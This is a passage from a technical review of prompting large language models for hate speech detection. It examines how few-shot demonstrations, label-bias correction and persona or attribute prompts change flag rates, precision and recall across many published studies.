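Three "Yes" demonstrations raised acceptance by 20 to 30 points above the human level, but three "No" demonstrations did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model was already biased towards "Yes", so a majority of "No" labels had to offset that bias. They did not record the label probabilities that could confirm this. They also tested each imbalance with only one set of demonstrations, and the set with three "Yes" labels had a different mix of question types.

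If the explanation is right, the direction of a model's existing bias matters as much as the balance of labels in the prompt, and that direction varies. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate preference for "No" on yes-or-no datasets in all the models it tested with few-shot prompts. Extra hateful examples might therefore cause heavy over-flagging in one model and have little effect in another.

### Collapse with balanced demonstrations

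Balancing the labels does not always prevent collapse. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested three diffusion language models and two ordinary ones, which write from left to right. A diffusion model starts with blank positions and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides.

They tried 20 pairs of label words with 4 to 30 demonstrations in four orders. Two of the pairs, clean/toxic and safe/unsafe, resemble the labels in content moderation. Guo and Yuan used these two pairs for safety classification, a different task from detecting hate speech. The table gives the share of 200 test sentences that each model labelled "clean" or "safe" after eight demonstrations with alternating labels. The correct share is 50%.

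| Model | Type | Labelled "clean" | Labelled "safe" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | Diffusion | 100% | 35% |
| iLLaDA-8B-Base | Diffusion | 43% | 0% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Diffusion, chat-tuned | 100% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Ordinary, chat-tuned | 61% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Ordinary | 46% | 0% |

Guo and Yuan say a model has collapsed if it gives one label at least 80% of the time and its accuracy is close to chance. In several of the table's results, the model gave every text the same label. These collapses went in both directions, as the two LLaDA models labelled everything "clean" while iLLaDA and Qwen3.5 never answered "safe".

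When the labels were "safe" and "unsafe", iLLaDA and Qwen3.5 answered "safe" at most 3% of the time, regardless of the order or number of demonstrations. For iLLaDA, the demonstrations caused this imbalance by reversing a slight preference for "safe", which had an average probability of 0.61 without them. Llama-3's answers, in contrast, became more evenly split between the two labels as the number of demonstrations grew.

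In other cases, the order of the demonstrations affected which label the model chose. iLLaDA labelled 43% of sentences "clean" when the demonstrations alternated between labels, but only 1% when all the "clean" demonstrations came first and all the "toxic" ones last. Recency bias would explain this drop, but not some other results, in which models given alternating demonstrations were less likely to choose the label that came last.

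Of the 45 combinations of model and label pair that collapsed, 33 collapsed towards the label word that the model already favoured without demonstrations.

Guo and Yuan also found a way to predict collapse without generating any answers. They run the prompt through the model once, read the probabilities of the two labels and calculate the separation:

separation = log(*P*(first label) / *P*(second label))

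A separation of 0 means that the two labels are equally likely, and a separation of 3 means that the first is about 20 times as likely as the second. The method predicted collapse when a prompt's separation over the test sentences was above 3 or below −3. Across 1,502 settings, 92.5% of these predictions were correct, and the method found 84.7% of the collapses.

The test sentences were evenly split between the two classes. The check requires a sample with similar numbers of hateful and harmless comments, because even a good hate speech classifier would have a strongly one-sided average on a feed where almost every post is harmless.

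### How far this applies to chat models

Label collapse also occurs in models other than diffusion models. With eight alternating demonstrations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct collapsed on 13 of the 18 label pairs for which Guo and Yuan could read its answers reliably, and Qwen3.5 on 7 of 20. But many of the pairs were odd labels for the task, such as "fast" and "slow" for film reviews, so these counts overstate the risk with sensible labels.

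One failure seems specific to the chat-tuned diffusion model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. With the labels "true" and "false", its probabilities after a single pass still distinguished the two classes, but its generated answers collapsed to "true" once it had filled in the blanks over several rounds. Neither ordinary model had a lasting gap between its probabilities and its generated answers.

The prompt format limits how far these results apply to everyday use. Guo and Yuan put the demonstrations in plain text, each followed by "Answer:" and a label, whereas chat models normally receive a conversation in a chat format. Liu compared the two formats in a small test of instruction-tuned models. In plain text, demonstrations that all had the wrong label lowered accuracy by 52 to 87 points compared with balanced ones. In the chat format, the drop was only 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct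 did better with the one-sided demonstrations than with the balanced ones.

*RBCorr* reports that larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly than smaller and base versions. Fei and colleagues still found label bias in an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Correcting it raised the model's average macro-F1 on the three tweet tasks from 0.585 to 0.719.

These experiments give good reason to check a chat model for label bias, but they can't show how large the bias is in a leading commercial model of 2026, because the most detailed evidence comes from base models and from models with at most 9 billion parameters.

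### Correcting for label bias

Label-bias correction estimates how much a model favours each label when the input gives it no reason to, and then cancels that preference. For each label, the user divides its probability for the comment by its average probability on uninformative input, with the same prompt and demonstrations:

corrected score(label) = *P*(label | comment, prompt) / average *P*(label | uninformative input, prompt)

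The predicted label is the one with the highest corrected score. Suppose a model gives a comment a probability of 0.70 for "hateful" and 0.30 for "not hateful", and averages 0.80 and 0.20 on uninformative input. The corrected scores are 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 for "hateful" and 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for "not hateful". The label changes to "not hateful" because the model gave "hateful" a lower probability for this comment than it does on average for text with no content.

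With two labels whose probabilities add up to 1, the correction is the same as moving the cut-off from 0.5 to the baseline, here 0.80. Moving the cut-off doesn't change the ranking of comments, so the correction can't fix cases where the model ranks a quoted slur above a real attack.

Zhao and colleagues call their version contextual calibration. Its purpose differs from that of confidence calibration, which makes a model's confidence match how often it is right. They used "N/A", an empty text and a mask marker as uninformative inputs and averaged the three results. With four demonstrations, the method raised the small GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3 had less bias to correct on that task and gained less than one percentage point. The biggest improvement on any task was 30 percentage points.

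"N/A" can't be used to measure domain-label bias because it contains none of the dataset's vocabulary. Fei and colleagues instead made strings of random words from the texts to be classified, each as long as the average text, and averaged the results over 20 strings. This method needs no labelled data, and 50 unlabelled texts were enough for a stable estimate. The table gives macro-F1 on four hate speech tasks with eight demonstrations.

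| Model and dataset | No correction | Content-free input | Random words from the dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J, TweetEval-hate | 0.328 | 0.364 | 0.612 |
| GPT-J, white supremacist forum | 0.515 | 0.416 | 0.573 |
| GPT-J, ETHOS | 0.484 | 0.601 | 0.702 |
| GPT-J, ETHOS (race) | 0.364 | 0.448 | 0.514 |
| GPT-3, TweetEval-hate | 0.368 | 0.495 | 0.590 |
| GPT-3, white supremacist forum | 0.499 | 0.470 | 0.520 |
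| GPT-3, ETHOS (race) | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.470 |

Correction using random words from the dataset improved results in all seven cases, while correction using content-free input made three of them worse. The best scores were still modest. On TweetEval-hate, the classifier flagged most tweets before correction and was usable but still weak afterwards.

Correction is less reliable once a model has collapsed. Guo and Yuan tried several methods on 45 collapsed settings with eight demonstrations. Content-free input and random words from the dataset each repaired 16. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average separation across all test texts from each text's own, restored a balanced split in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores carried no information about the text once the shared shift was removed, so no cut-off could have separated the classes. Liu found that contextual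 calibration left a gap of 40 points on the dog and cat task.

Batch calibration would be risky on a real feed. It sets the cut-off at the batch's average score, which suits Guo and Yuan's evenly split test sentences. If 99% of comments are harmless, the average score will be close to the average for harmless ones, and the classifier could flag almost half of them. The other two methods also ignore how common hate is. Their cut-off is the score the model gives to uninformative text, which may be far too low for acceptable precision when hate is rare.

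*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that common correction methods assume each label is a single token. When labels such as "hateful" and "not hateful" differ in token length, their probabilities are not directly comparable. The paper proposes a correction that scores the whole label, but when Guo and Yuan tried it on 15 collapsed cases, it repaired none of them. Single-token labels such as "1" and "0" avoid the length problem, though a model may still prefer one of them.

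All these methods need the label probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A user can still send such a model random words from the dataset and count how often it answers "hateful", which would reveal a strong bias. To correct the label of a particular comment, the user also needs a score for that comment. Running the prompt several times and calculating the share of runs that give the same label is only a rough and costly substitute.

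## Few-shot prompts for hate speech: gains, failures and collapse

Adding examples to a prompt can reduce false alarms, increase them or make little difference. The effect is clearest in studies that run the same model on the same comments with and without examples. Several of these studies use broader labels than hate speech, such as "toxic" or "offensive", so the change within each study is more informative than the scores themselves.

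In early tests by Chiu and colleagues, GPT-3 got 56% of answers right with a zero-shot prompt. *An Investigation of Large Language Models for Real-World Hate Speech Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 could reach about 85% with demonstrations. But when Guo and colleagues gave ten demonstrations to the later GPT-3.5, its precision on English posts fell.

### Ten demonstrations, three outcomes

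Guo and colleagues used 2,000 posts from HateXplain, half of them hateful, and left out posts labelled merely offensive. Their zero-shot prompt asked whether the comment was hate speech and offered the answers "a. Yes" and "b. No". The few-shot prompt added five hateful and five non-hateful demonstrations, drawn randomly from the same dataset. Guo and colleagues also ran both kinds of prompt on 1,000 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, half of them sexist. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Zubair and colleagues also used ten demonstrations, five toxic and five non-toxic, when prompting GPT-3.5 on Urdu comments written in Latin script.

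The table gives each measure first without the demonstrations and then with them. The flag rates, the false positive rates and all the Urdu figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Harmful share | Flag rate | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English, hate speech | 50% | 66% → 72% | 72% → 67% | 95% → 97% | 37% → 48% |
| Chinese, sexism | 50% | 25% → 26% | 73% → 81% | 36% → 42% | 13% → 10% |
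| Urdu, toxicity | 18% | 44% → 23% | 39% → 70% | 95% → 88% | 33% → 8% |

All three tests used a version of GPT-3.5 and the same number and balance of demonstrations, but the model flagged more posts in English, about as many in Chinese and half as many in Urdu.

For Urdu, Zubair and colleagues report that precision rose from 0.68 to 0.83 and recall from 0.81 to 0.90. These can't be the scores for toxic comments. With 18% of comments toxic, a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.81 would give an accuracy of about 90%, but the published accuracy of the zero-shot prompt is 72%. The figures do fit averages over the toxic and non-toxic classes. If *M* is the average recall of the two classes, *A* the accuracy and *p* the prevalence, the recall for toxic comments is

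*R* = (2(1 − *p*)*M* − *A*) / (1 − 2*p*)

This gives 95% for the zero-shot prompt and 88% for the few-shot prompt. The demonstrations therefore made GPT-3.5 miss more toxic comments but removed about three quarters of its false alarms.

The Urdu test also had a data leak. Zubair and colleagues split the data into 728 batches of about 100 comments. For each batch, they used ten of its comments as demonstrations and then classified the whole batch, so the prompt already contained the correct labels for ten of the comments being tested. An average batch has 18 toxic comments, and the prompt included the labels for more than a quarter of them.

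However, the leak can't explain most of the improvement. Even if GPT-3.5 got all ten of those comments right, its false positive rate on the others would be about 9%, far below the zero-shot prompt's 33%. Its recall on the other toxic comments would be about 84%.

Zubair's 2025 master's thesis, *Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu*, reports the same experiment on the same data with the same scores, so it does not count as a second result. A 2026 paper by the same team, *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, also uses this dataset, but it compares zero-shot models with fine-tuned ones.

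According to the thesis, each batch had a new random set of demonstrations. The Urdu scores therefore average over hundreds of sets, whereas Guo and colleagues used a single set of ten. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering four demonstrations could change accuracy by almost 40 points, so the loss of precision in English may partly reflect an unlucky choice of examples. Guo and colleagues suggest that ten random examples may not cover the many types of hate speech. That would explain missed hate speech better than it explains these results, in which recall rose and the extra errors were false alarms.

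The Chinese result is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues attribute the low recall to language, but GPT-3.5 also found only 31% of the sexist tweets in an English dataset with a zero-shot prompt, so it may have applied a narrow definition of sexism. The published scores must also contain an error, because accuracy cannot fall from 68% to 66% when precision and recall both rise on the same posts. The zero-shot precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 61%.

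Guo and colleagues then added a written reason before the label in each of the ten demonstrations to make a chain-of-thought prompt, which leads the model to reason in writing before it answers. In English, precision rose to 80% and recall stayed at 95%, the best result of their four prompts. In Chinese, recall fell to 21%. GPT-3.5 flagged 59% of English posts, down from 72% with the plain few-shot prompt, and 12% of Chinese posts, down from 26%. Flagging less helped in English, where the model had been flagging too many posts, but hurt in Chinese, where it had been flagging too few.

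*Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) summarises this study as finding that few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts help. For English, only the prompt with written reasons helped. The plain few-shot prompt had the lowest accuracy, precision and F1 of the four prompts.

### One example or three

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Arabic Dialects* (Fallatah, 2025) shows that a few examples in the prompt can substantially change how often a model flags text. Four models judged whether Saudi tweets were offensive, using prompts with zero, one or three randomly chosen examples. On a balanced set of 1,600 tweets, every model's F1 was three to six points higher with three examples than with none.

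Fallatah also tested 1,600 tweets, of which 27% were offensive, the same share as in the dataset. The published scores are again averages over the two classes, but the same formula gives approximate figures for offensive tweets, with recall accurate to within about three points. Each cell gives the results with zero, one and three examples.

| Model | Flag rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
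| GPT-4o | 30%, 40%, 32% | 74%, 64%, 72% | 81%, 94%, 83% |
| LLaMA3 | 25%, 40%, 31% | 75%, 61%, 70% | 69%, 87%, 79% |
| Gemma2-9B | 50%, 55%, 39% | 51%, 49%, 61% | 93%, 97%, 87% |
| ALLaM-7B | 22%, 44%, 36% | 76%, 56%, 63% | 61%, 91%, 82% |

The one-shot prompt made every model flag more tweets. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic and English, flagged twice as many. It missed one in ten offensive tweets, down from almost four in ten, but almost half its flags were wrong.

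With three examples, the flag rates fell again. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same as with the zero-shot prompt, with a macro-F1 of 0.84 for both. Gemma2, which had flagged half the tweets, gained ten points of precision and lost about six of recall. LLaMA3 and ALLaM caught more offensive tweets than with the zero-shot prompt, but with lower precision. The average recall of the two classes rose by three to five points in every model except GPT-4o, so these changes were not only shifts in the threshold.

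It is unclear why one example had such an effect. Fallatah writes that the one-shot prompt had a single labelled example, but the sample prompt in the paper has two, an offensive tweet followed by a non-offensive one. If the prompt actually used had only an offensive example, majority label bias would explain the extra flags. If it had both, neither majority label bias nor recency bias would explain them, because the labels were balanced and the last example was labelled "not".

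With three examples, GPT-4o's false positive rate was 17.5% on the balanced set and 12.1% on the unbalanced one. Fallatah attributes this to a bias toward the majority class in unbalanced data. But each prompt contains only one tweet to classify, so GPT-4o had no information about what share of the set was offensive. The gap more likely comes from differences in the tweets or demonstrations selected.

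### Demonstrations that resemble the comment

Random examples may have little in common with the comment the model must judge. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared three ways of choosing examples. It used HateCheck, a test set of 3,728 short sentences, 69% of them hateful. Every few-shot prompt had eight examples, alternating between hateful and non-hateful.

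For the "random" prompt, Bateni drew one set of demonstrations and used it throughout. For the "diverse" prompt, Bateni used a text-similarity model to sort the sentences of each class into four clusters, then took the most central sentence from each. For the "nearest" prompt, Bateni used the similarity model to find the four hateful and four non-hateful sentences closest to the one being classified, so the demonstrations changed every time. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.

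| Model | Zero-shot | Random | Diverse | Nearest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.0 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 87.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, with HateCheck's definition | 82.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 84.1 |

The nearest examples gave the best score for every model, with or without a definition in the prompt. They helped mainly by reducing false positives. Averaged over all 36 combinations of model, definition and prompt, the false positive rate was 32% and recall was 96%. In the best combination, Llama with the nearest examples and no definition, the false positive rate was 8% and recall was also 96%.

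The models' typical errors suggest why similar examples helped. On average, the models correctly classified only about 23% of insults to individuals, which HateCheck labels non-hateful, and about 39% of sentences that quote hate to denounce it. The random set illustrated neither case, and two of its four non-hateful examples were simple compliments, such as "Gay people are fantastic." When the sentence to classify is an insult to an individual, the nearest non-hateful examples are likely to include similar insults, so the model can see from the prompt that HateCheck does not count them as hate.

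HateCheck makes this method look better than it would on a real feed. Most of its sentences come from templates, and Bateni took the demonstrations from the test set itself, excluding only the sentence being judged. For "I hate women", the closest hateful example is "I despise women". A platform would rarely have such a close match with a reliable label. However, each prompt had four examples of each class, so the model still had to work out which ones applied.

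Adding examples to the prompt sometimes lowered scores. HateCheck's definition alone raised Gemma's macro-F1 from 75.0 to 82.5, but adding the random examples to it lowered the score to 78.5. With a more structured definition, the random examples lowered Gemma's score by 4.5 points. Bateni suggests that small models perform less well with long, complex prompts. But Gemma is only slightly smaller than the other two models, and eight nearest examples raised its score even with a definition in the prompt, so the choice of examples must have mattered as well as the prompt's length.

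### Results in eight languages

Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested few-shot prompts on less uniform text. They combined one, three or five examples from each dataset's training split with various instructions, such as to act as a moderator or to reason step by step. The table compares the best zero-shot and few-shot macro-F1 scores in each language.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
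| Spanish | 63.1 → 68.9 | 64.8 → 68.9 |
| Portuguese | 70.8 → 73.7 | 73.4 → 72.6 |
| Hindi | 52.1 → 54.9 | 53.8 → 49.6 |
| Arabic | 62.7 → 64.7 | 70.6 → 67.4 |
| French | 55.2 → 51.5 | 55.6 → 52.2 |
| Italian | 75.9 → 76.2 | 73.3 → 76.6 |
| German | 50.2 → 75.2 | 50.2 → 77.6 |
| Turkish | 76.2 → 81.8 | 75.9 → 77.0 |

Llama's score rose in seven of the eight languages and Qwen's in four. German accounts for most of the overall gain. The German dataset consists of examples that annotators created to be hard to classify, and both models did poorly on it without demonstrations. Across the other seven languages, Llama's score rose by an average of 2.3 points and Qwen's fell by 0.5.

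Demonstrations helped more consistently on the multilingual versions of HateCheck, where the few-shot score was higher in 13 of 14 comparisons. This may be a reason to be cautious about the Delft results, which come only from the English version.

The best zero-shot and few-shot prompts often differed in their instructions too. For Spanish, Llama's best zero-shot prompt told it to act as a classifier, while its best few-shot prompt had five examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the change in performance may therefore come from the wording rather than the examples. Picking the best of many prompts also favours whichever kind the researchers tried in more versions.

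Macro-F1 doesn't measure whether the demonstrations made the models flag more or less. The French and Hindi scores are the hardest to interpret, because only 11% of the French tweets and 12% of the Hindi tweets were hateful. A classifier that flagged nothing would score about 47 in both languages, and Qwen's few-shot score in Hindi was less than three points higher.

### Signs of collapse

A confusion matrix or flag rate would show whether demonstrations made a model give every comment the same label. Fallatah's three-shot matrices show no such collapse. Bateni's lowest macro-F1 for any few-shot prompt was 77.6, while flagging every sentence would have scored about 41.

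The strongest sign of collapse after adding demonstrations is a shift toward "not toxic" answers. In *"Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!"*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected Chinese utterances that adults considered harmless and asked young people aged 13 to 21 whether they found them toxic. The researchers then tested how well five models could predict these answers, using prompts that already described the young person and the features of the text associated with perceived toxicity.

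| Model | Accuracy without demonstrations | Accuracy with demonstrations |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 70.0% |
| GLM-4 | 64.4% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 57.2% | 48.2% |

Llama's F1 fell from 0.573 to 0.375, a much larger drop than in its accuracy, which tends to happen when a model gives most items the same label. The scores of the fine-tuned classifiers in the study imply that about 57% of the test utterances were toxic. If that also holds for Llama's test, Llama most plausibly labeled more than 90% of the utterances non-toxic. Li and colleagues give no confusion matrix for Llama, so this is only an inference from its accuracy and F1.

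On another task in the study, sorting toxic utterances into seven types, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 32% without demonstrations to 22% with them. Always answering "offensive language", the most common type, would have scored about 51%, so DeepSeek-R1 was making many kinds of mistakes and had not settled on that label. All five models did worse at this task with demonstrations, though GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

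Refusals can produce scores that look like collapse. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025) gave Llama-2-7B 4, 8 or 16 examples in four languages. Its F1 stayed between 33 and 43, compared with 33 to 38 for the zero-shot prompt. A model that gave every comment the same label would score about 33 on evenly split data. But Llama-2-7B often refused to classify, and the software took its label from the first matching keyword in each reply, so a refusal that mentioned hate speech could have counted as a "hate speech" label. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model first, so the results don't isolate the effect of prompting.

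The Delft experiment, which used newer models, produced almost no unusable answers. Bateni allowed up to four more attempts when a reply had no readable label, and only one of about 134,000 classifications failed after all attempts. It failed because Llama, given a zero-shot prompt, misspelled "prediction".

The apparent collapse of the untuned Llama-3-8B on the Urdu comments involved no demonstrations and probably no prompt. Zubair gives no prompt for that test in the thesis and set the models up for sequence classification when fine-tuning them. This supports the earlier suspicion that the untuned model was tested with an untrained classification head.

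Fine-tuned classifiers can collapse too. MetaHateBERT, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the young people's labels, had a recall of 99.0% and a precision of 56.7%, so it flagged about 99% of the utterances. Its F1 of 0.721 was also the highest of the fine-tuned classifiers.

Mixtral flagged every SBIC post, which remains the clearest case of a model collapsing towards "hateful" with demonstrations in the prompt. But Zhang and colleagues had no zero-shot version of that prompt for comparison, so the demonstrations may not have caused the collapse.

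### Which conditions matter

The evidence is best for choosing examples by similarity, because Bateni changed how the examples were chosen and kept their number, balance and order the same. The size of the benefit on ordinary posts is uncertain. Taking examples from the same datasets as the test posts does not guarantee an improvement, since Ghorbanpour and colleagues did this and some scores still fell.

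The evidence on the effect of the number of examples is weaker. Going from one example to three changed the Arabic flag rates by as much as 16 points, but the three-shot prompts also had different examples and possibly a different balance of labels. Separating these effects would require testing many randomly drawn sets of examples at each number. The Urdu experiment tested many sets, but all of them had ten examples.

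None of these studies changed the balance or order of the labels while keeping the examples the same, so they don't test how much majority label bias and recency bias affect hate speech classification. Bateni alternated the classes to avoid such biases, but this meant the last example was always hateful. Running the same prompts in reverse order would show whether ending on a hateful example contributed to the false alarms.

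A model given balanced demonstrations will not necessarily flag half of all comments. In the Urdu test, half the demonstrations were toxic, yet GPT-3.5's flag rate fell from 44% to 23%, close to the true share of 18%. The model apparently learned something from the examples about what the annotators considered toxic, beyond how often each label appeared.

Larger models may be less sensitive to demonstrations. GPT-4o gained about two points of accuracy in the youth study, and its macro-F1 on the unbalanced Arabic set was the same with zero-shot and three-shot prompts. Smaller models' scores changed more, in both directions. Gemma2's macro-F1 on the same Arabic tweets rose from 0.72 to 0.79, while Gemma-2-2B lost up to 4.5 points in the Delft study. But these models also differ in developer and training, so isolating the effect of size would require testing several sizes of one model with the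 same demonstrations.

The effect of language is just as hard to isolate, because each language had its own dataset, definition and share of hateful posts. A poor zero-shot result doesn't reliably predict that demonstrations will help. Two of the largest improvements, in German and Latin-script Urdu, came where the zero-shot prompt had done badly and left more errors to correct. But the zero-shot prompts also did badly in French, where demonstrations made both models worse, and on HateXplain demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's false positive rate from an already high 37% to 48%.

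## Prompts that add identity, persona or other attributes

An attribute prompt gives the model information beyond the comment and the general task. It may name the group being attacked, describe the person whose judgement the model should predict, state the country the comment comes from, or list features that make a text hateful. Researchers try such prompts because people from different backgrounds often disagree about what is hateful, and because knowing the target might help the model recognise an attack.

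Most studies of attribute prompts report how closely the model's labels agree with human labels. Readers also need the flag rate, because agreement doesn't show whether the model flags more or fewer comments. Agreement can fall when the model flags as many comments as before but makes different mistakes, and it can rise just because a model that flagged too much now flags less.

### The target group

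*Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* (Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the similar text-davinci-003 and the smaller open model Flan-T5-large with zero-shot prompts. Some prompts supplied the target group, taken from human annotations, while others asked the model to name the target as well as the label. The paper reports that target information improved performance by 20% to 30% on average over a plain prompt.

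Part of that gain probably arose because the target gave away the correct label. In their implicit hate dataset, annotators had recorded targets only for implicitly hateful posts. Roy and colleagues removed the explicitly hateful posts for this test and entered "none" as the target of every non-hateful post. A classifier could therefore have labelled all 2,039 remaining posts correctly just by checking whether the target was "none". A platform would not have this information, since someone must read a post to record its target.

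Asking the model to name the target avoids the leak, but the results were mixed. On HateXplain, which has three labels, macro-F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.50 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.45 to 0.38 for text-davinci-003 and from 0.59 to 0.52 for Flan-T5-large. The average across the three hardly changed. These scores do not show whether the models flagged more or fewer posts.

Zhang and colleagues published enough figures to answer that question. The table compares the flag rates of their plain yes-or-no prompt and their prompt that also asked for the target. Both prompts contained six demonstrations, and the correct rate is again 50%.

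| Model | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7b | 63% → 70% | 47% → 60% | 47% → 50% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 72% → 67% | 84% → 52% | 50% → 57% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41% → 44% | 43% → 41% | 47% → 46% |

LLaMA-2-7b flagged more posts on all three datasets when it also had to name a target. Its recall then exceeded its precision by 24 points on Latent Hatred and 14 points on SBIC. On SBIC, its false positive rate rose from 18% to 33% and its accuracy fell from 79% to 77%.

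Mixtral changed in the opposite direction on SBIC. Its precision rose from 58% to 80%, while its recall fell from 99% to 83%. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 81%, so the target question did more than make Mixtral flag less often. GPT-3.5's flag rate changed by at most three points.

The models had to write the label before naming the target group, so naming the group could not have influenced the label. The effect must have come from the wording of the instruction or from the demonstrations. A prompt that asks for the target group first might work differently.

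### The annotator's background

Other prompts ask the model to predict how a particular person would label a comment. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* compared two zero-shot prompts on three open models. One asked how people were likely to label a text, and the other listed an annotator's demographic attributes and asked how that annotator was likely to label it. For both prompts, the researchers took the label from the probabilities of the tokens "0" and "1".

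One test set had 7,596 individual judgements from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, excluding those that people marked as unclear. About 29% of these judgements were "hateful". The other had 1,969 judgements of Reddit comments from the POPQUORN dataset, and 24% of them were "offensive". The table gives flag rates without and with the annotator's background, calculated from accuracy and average recall using the same formula as for the Urdu results.

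| Model | Measuring Hate Speech | POPQUORN |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 87% → 28% | 89% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% → 99.8% | 65% → 0.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 88% → 88% | 59% → 59% |

Mistral-7B collapsed on both datasets, giving nearly every item the same label. On the hate speech data, its published scores fit a confusion matrix in which it labelled all but 16 of the 7,596 items hateful. On POPQUORN, its scores imply that it labelled only five of the 1,969 items offensive, and only one of those labels was right. These results are the strongest evidence of collapse with an attribute prompt. Neither prompt contained demonstrations.

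Mistral already flagged 93% of the items as hateful without the added background, so the background explains little of the over-flagging. The change on POPQUORN is much larger, but the two prompts also ask different questions, one about "people" and the other about "the annotator", so the new wording may have contributed. Giving the model randomly chosen backgrounds with the same question would help to separate the effect of the background from that of the wording.

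With the background added, LLaMA-2's accuracy on the hate speech data rose from 41% to 69%, because the model had been flagging far too much and its flag rate came close to the true share of hateful items. But its recall fell from 99% to 45%. The background also made the model slightly worse at telling the two classes apart, as its AUC fell from 73.0% to 70.8%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hateful one. It does not depend on the cut-off, and guessing gives 50%.

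Mistral's AUC on the same data rose from 62.2% to 63.9%, even as it labelled almost everything hateful. Its scores still separated hateful from non-hateful text somewhat better than chance, so a higher cut-off could have made its labels more informative. On POPQUORN, its AUC fell from 54.7% to 46.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so moving the cut-off would not have produced a useful classifier.

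Background information was more useful to models trained on it. Adding it raised the AUC of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B by 0.6 points on the hate speech data and by 7.5 points on POPQUORN, which contains many comments that annotators disagreed about. The researchers also built a classifier that first judges the text alone, then adjusts the result for the annotator's background, mainly when the first judgement is uncertain. It helped most on disputed comments and could make results worse on comments where annotators agreed. An ordinary attribute prompt, by contrast, adds the background to every comment, even when it doesn't help.

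### Personas

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) gave three models 21 personas, each defined by one trait, such as being female, Muslim or 15 years old. The models labelled 500 HateXplain posts, of which about 60% were normal, 15% offensive and 25% hate speech.

On average, the models' labels were harsher than the reference labels with every persona, but the models also over-flagged without one. With almost every persona, GPT-OSS-120B labelled more than half of the offensive posts as hate speech. Mistral-Medium often made the same mistake and also labelled many normal posts as offensive. Qwen3-32B was less likely to wrongly label posts as hate speech, but it also often labelled normal posts as offensive.

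Most personas brought Mistral-Medium's labels closer to the reference labels, but all of them moved Qwen3's further away, and GPT-OSS's changed little. The personas that did best, including "male", "right-wing" and "atheist", had lower over-flagging rates. A persona may therefore help mainly by making an over-flagging model flag less text, as a higher cut-off would, without improving its ability to recognise hate speech.

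The persona could still change a post's label. One comment that seemed to mock white South Africans was labelled "hate speech" with the higher-education persona, "offensive" with the left-wing persona and "normal" with the right-wing persona.

Yang and colleagues measured agreement between personas with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. GPT-OSS scored between 0.81 and 0.86 within each group of related personas. Mistral-Medium scored at least 0.83 in every group except political views, where it scored 0.57. Qwen3 scored between 0.52 and 0.66. These scores make it unlikely that the models gave almost every post the same label, because the personas would then have few differences between posts to agree on, and alpha would usually be low.

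Smaller models can react much more strongly. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) assigned personas to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The personas were based on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular test that sorts people into 16 personality types. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limited scientific validity and use the types only as a structured way to vary the prompt.

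When prompted with the personality type ESFP, described as a spontaneous and playful entertainer, Qwen2.5-7B flagged all 20,620 tweets from the Davidson dataset, scoring "yes" above "no" for each one. With ENFP, which differs by one letter and was described as an enthusiastic and imaginative campaigner, it flagged only about 37%. Neither description mentions tolerance for offensive language.

Answering "yes" to every tweet fits the definition of label collapse, but the data make the result less conclusive. Yuan and colleagues kept only tweets that the original coders had labelled hateful or offensive, and only about 7% of these were hateful. A model that treats all offensive language as hate would also flag every tweet in this set, though it might not flag inoffensive tweets. They also report no results without a persona, so Qwen2.5 may have flagged nearly every tweet even without one.

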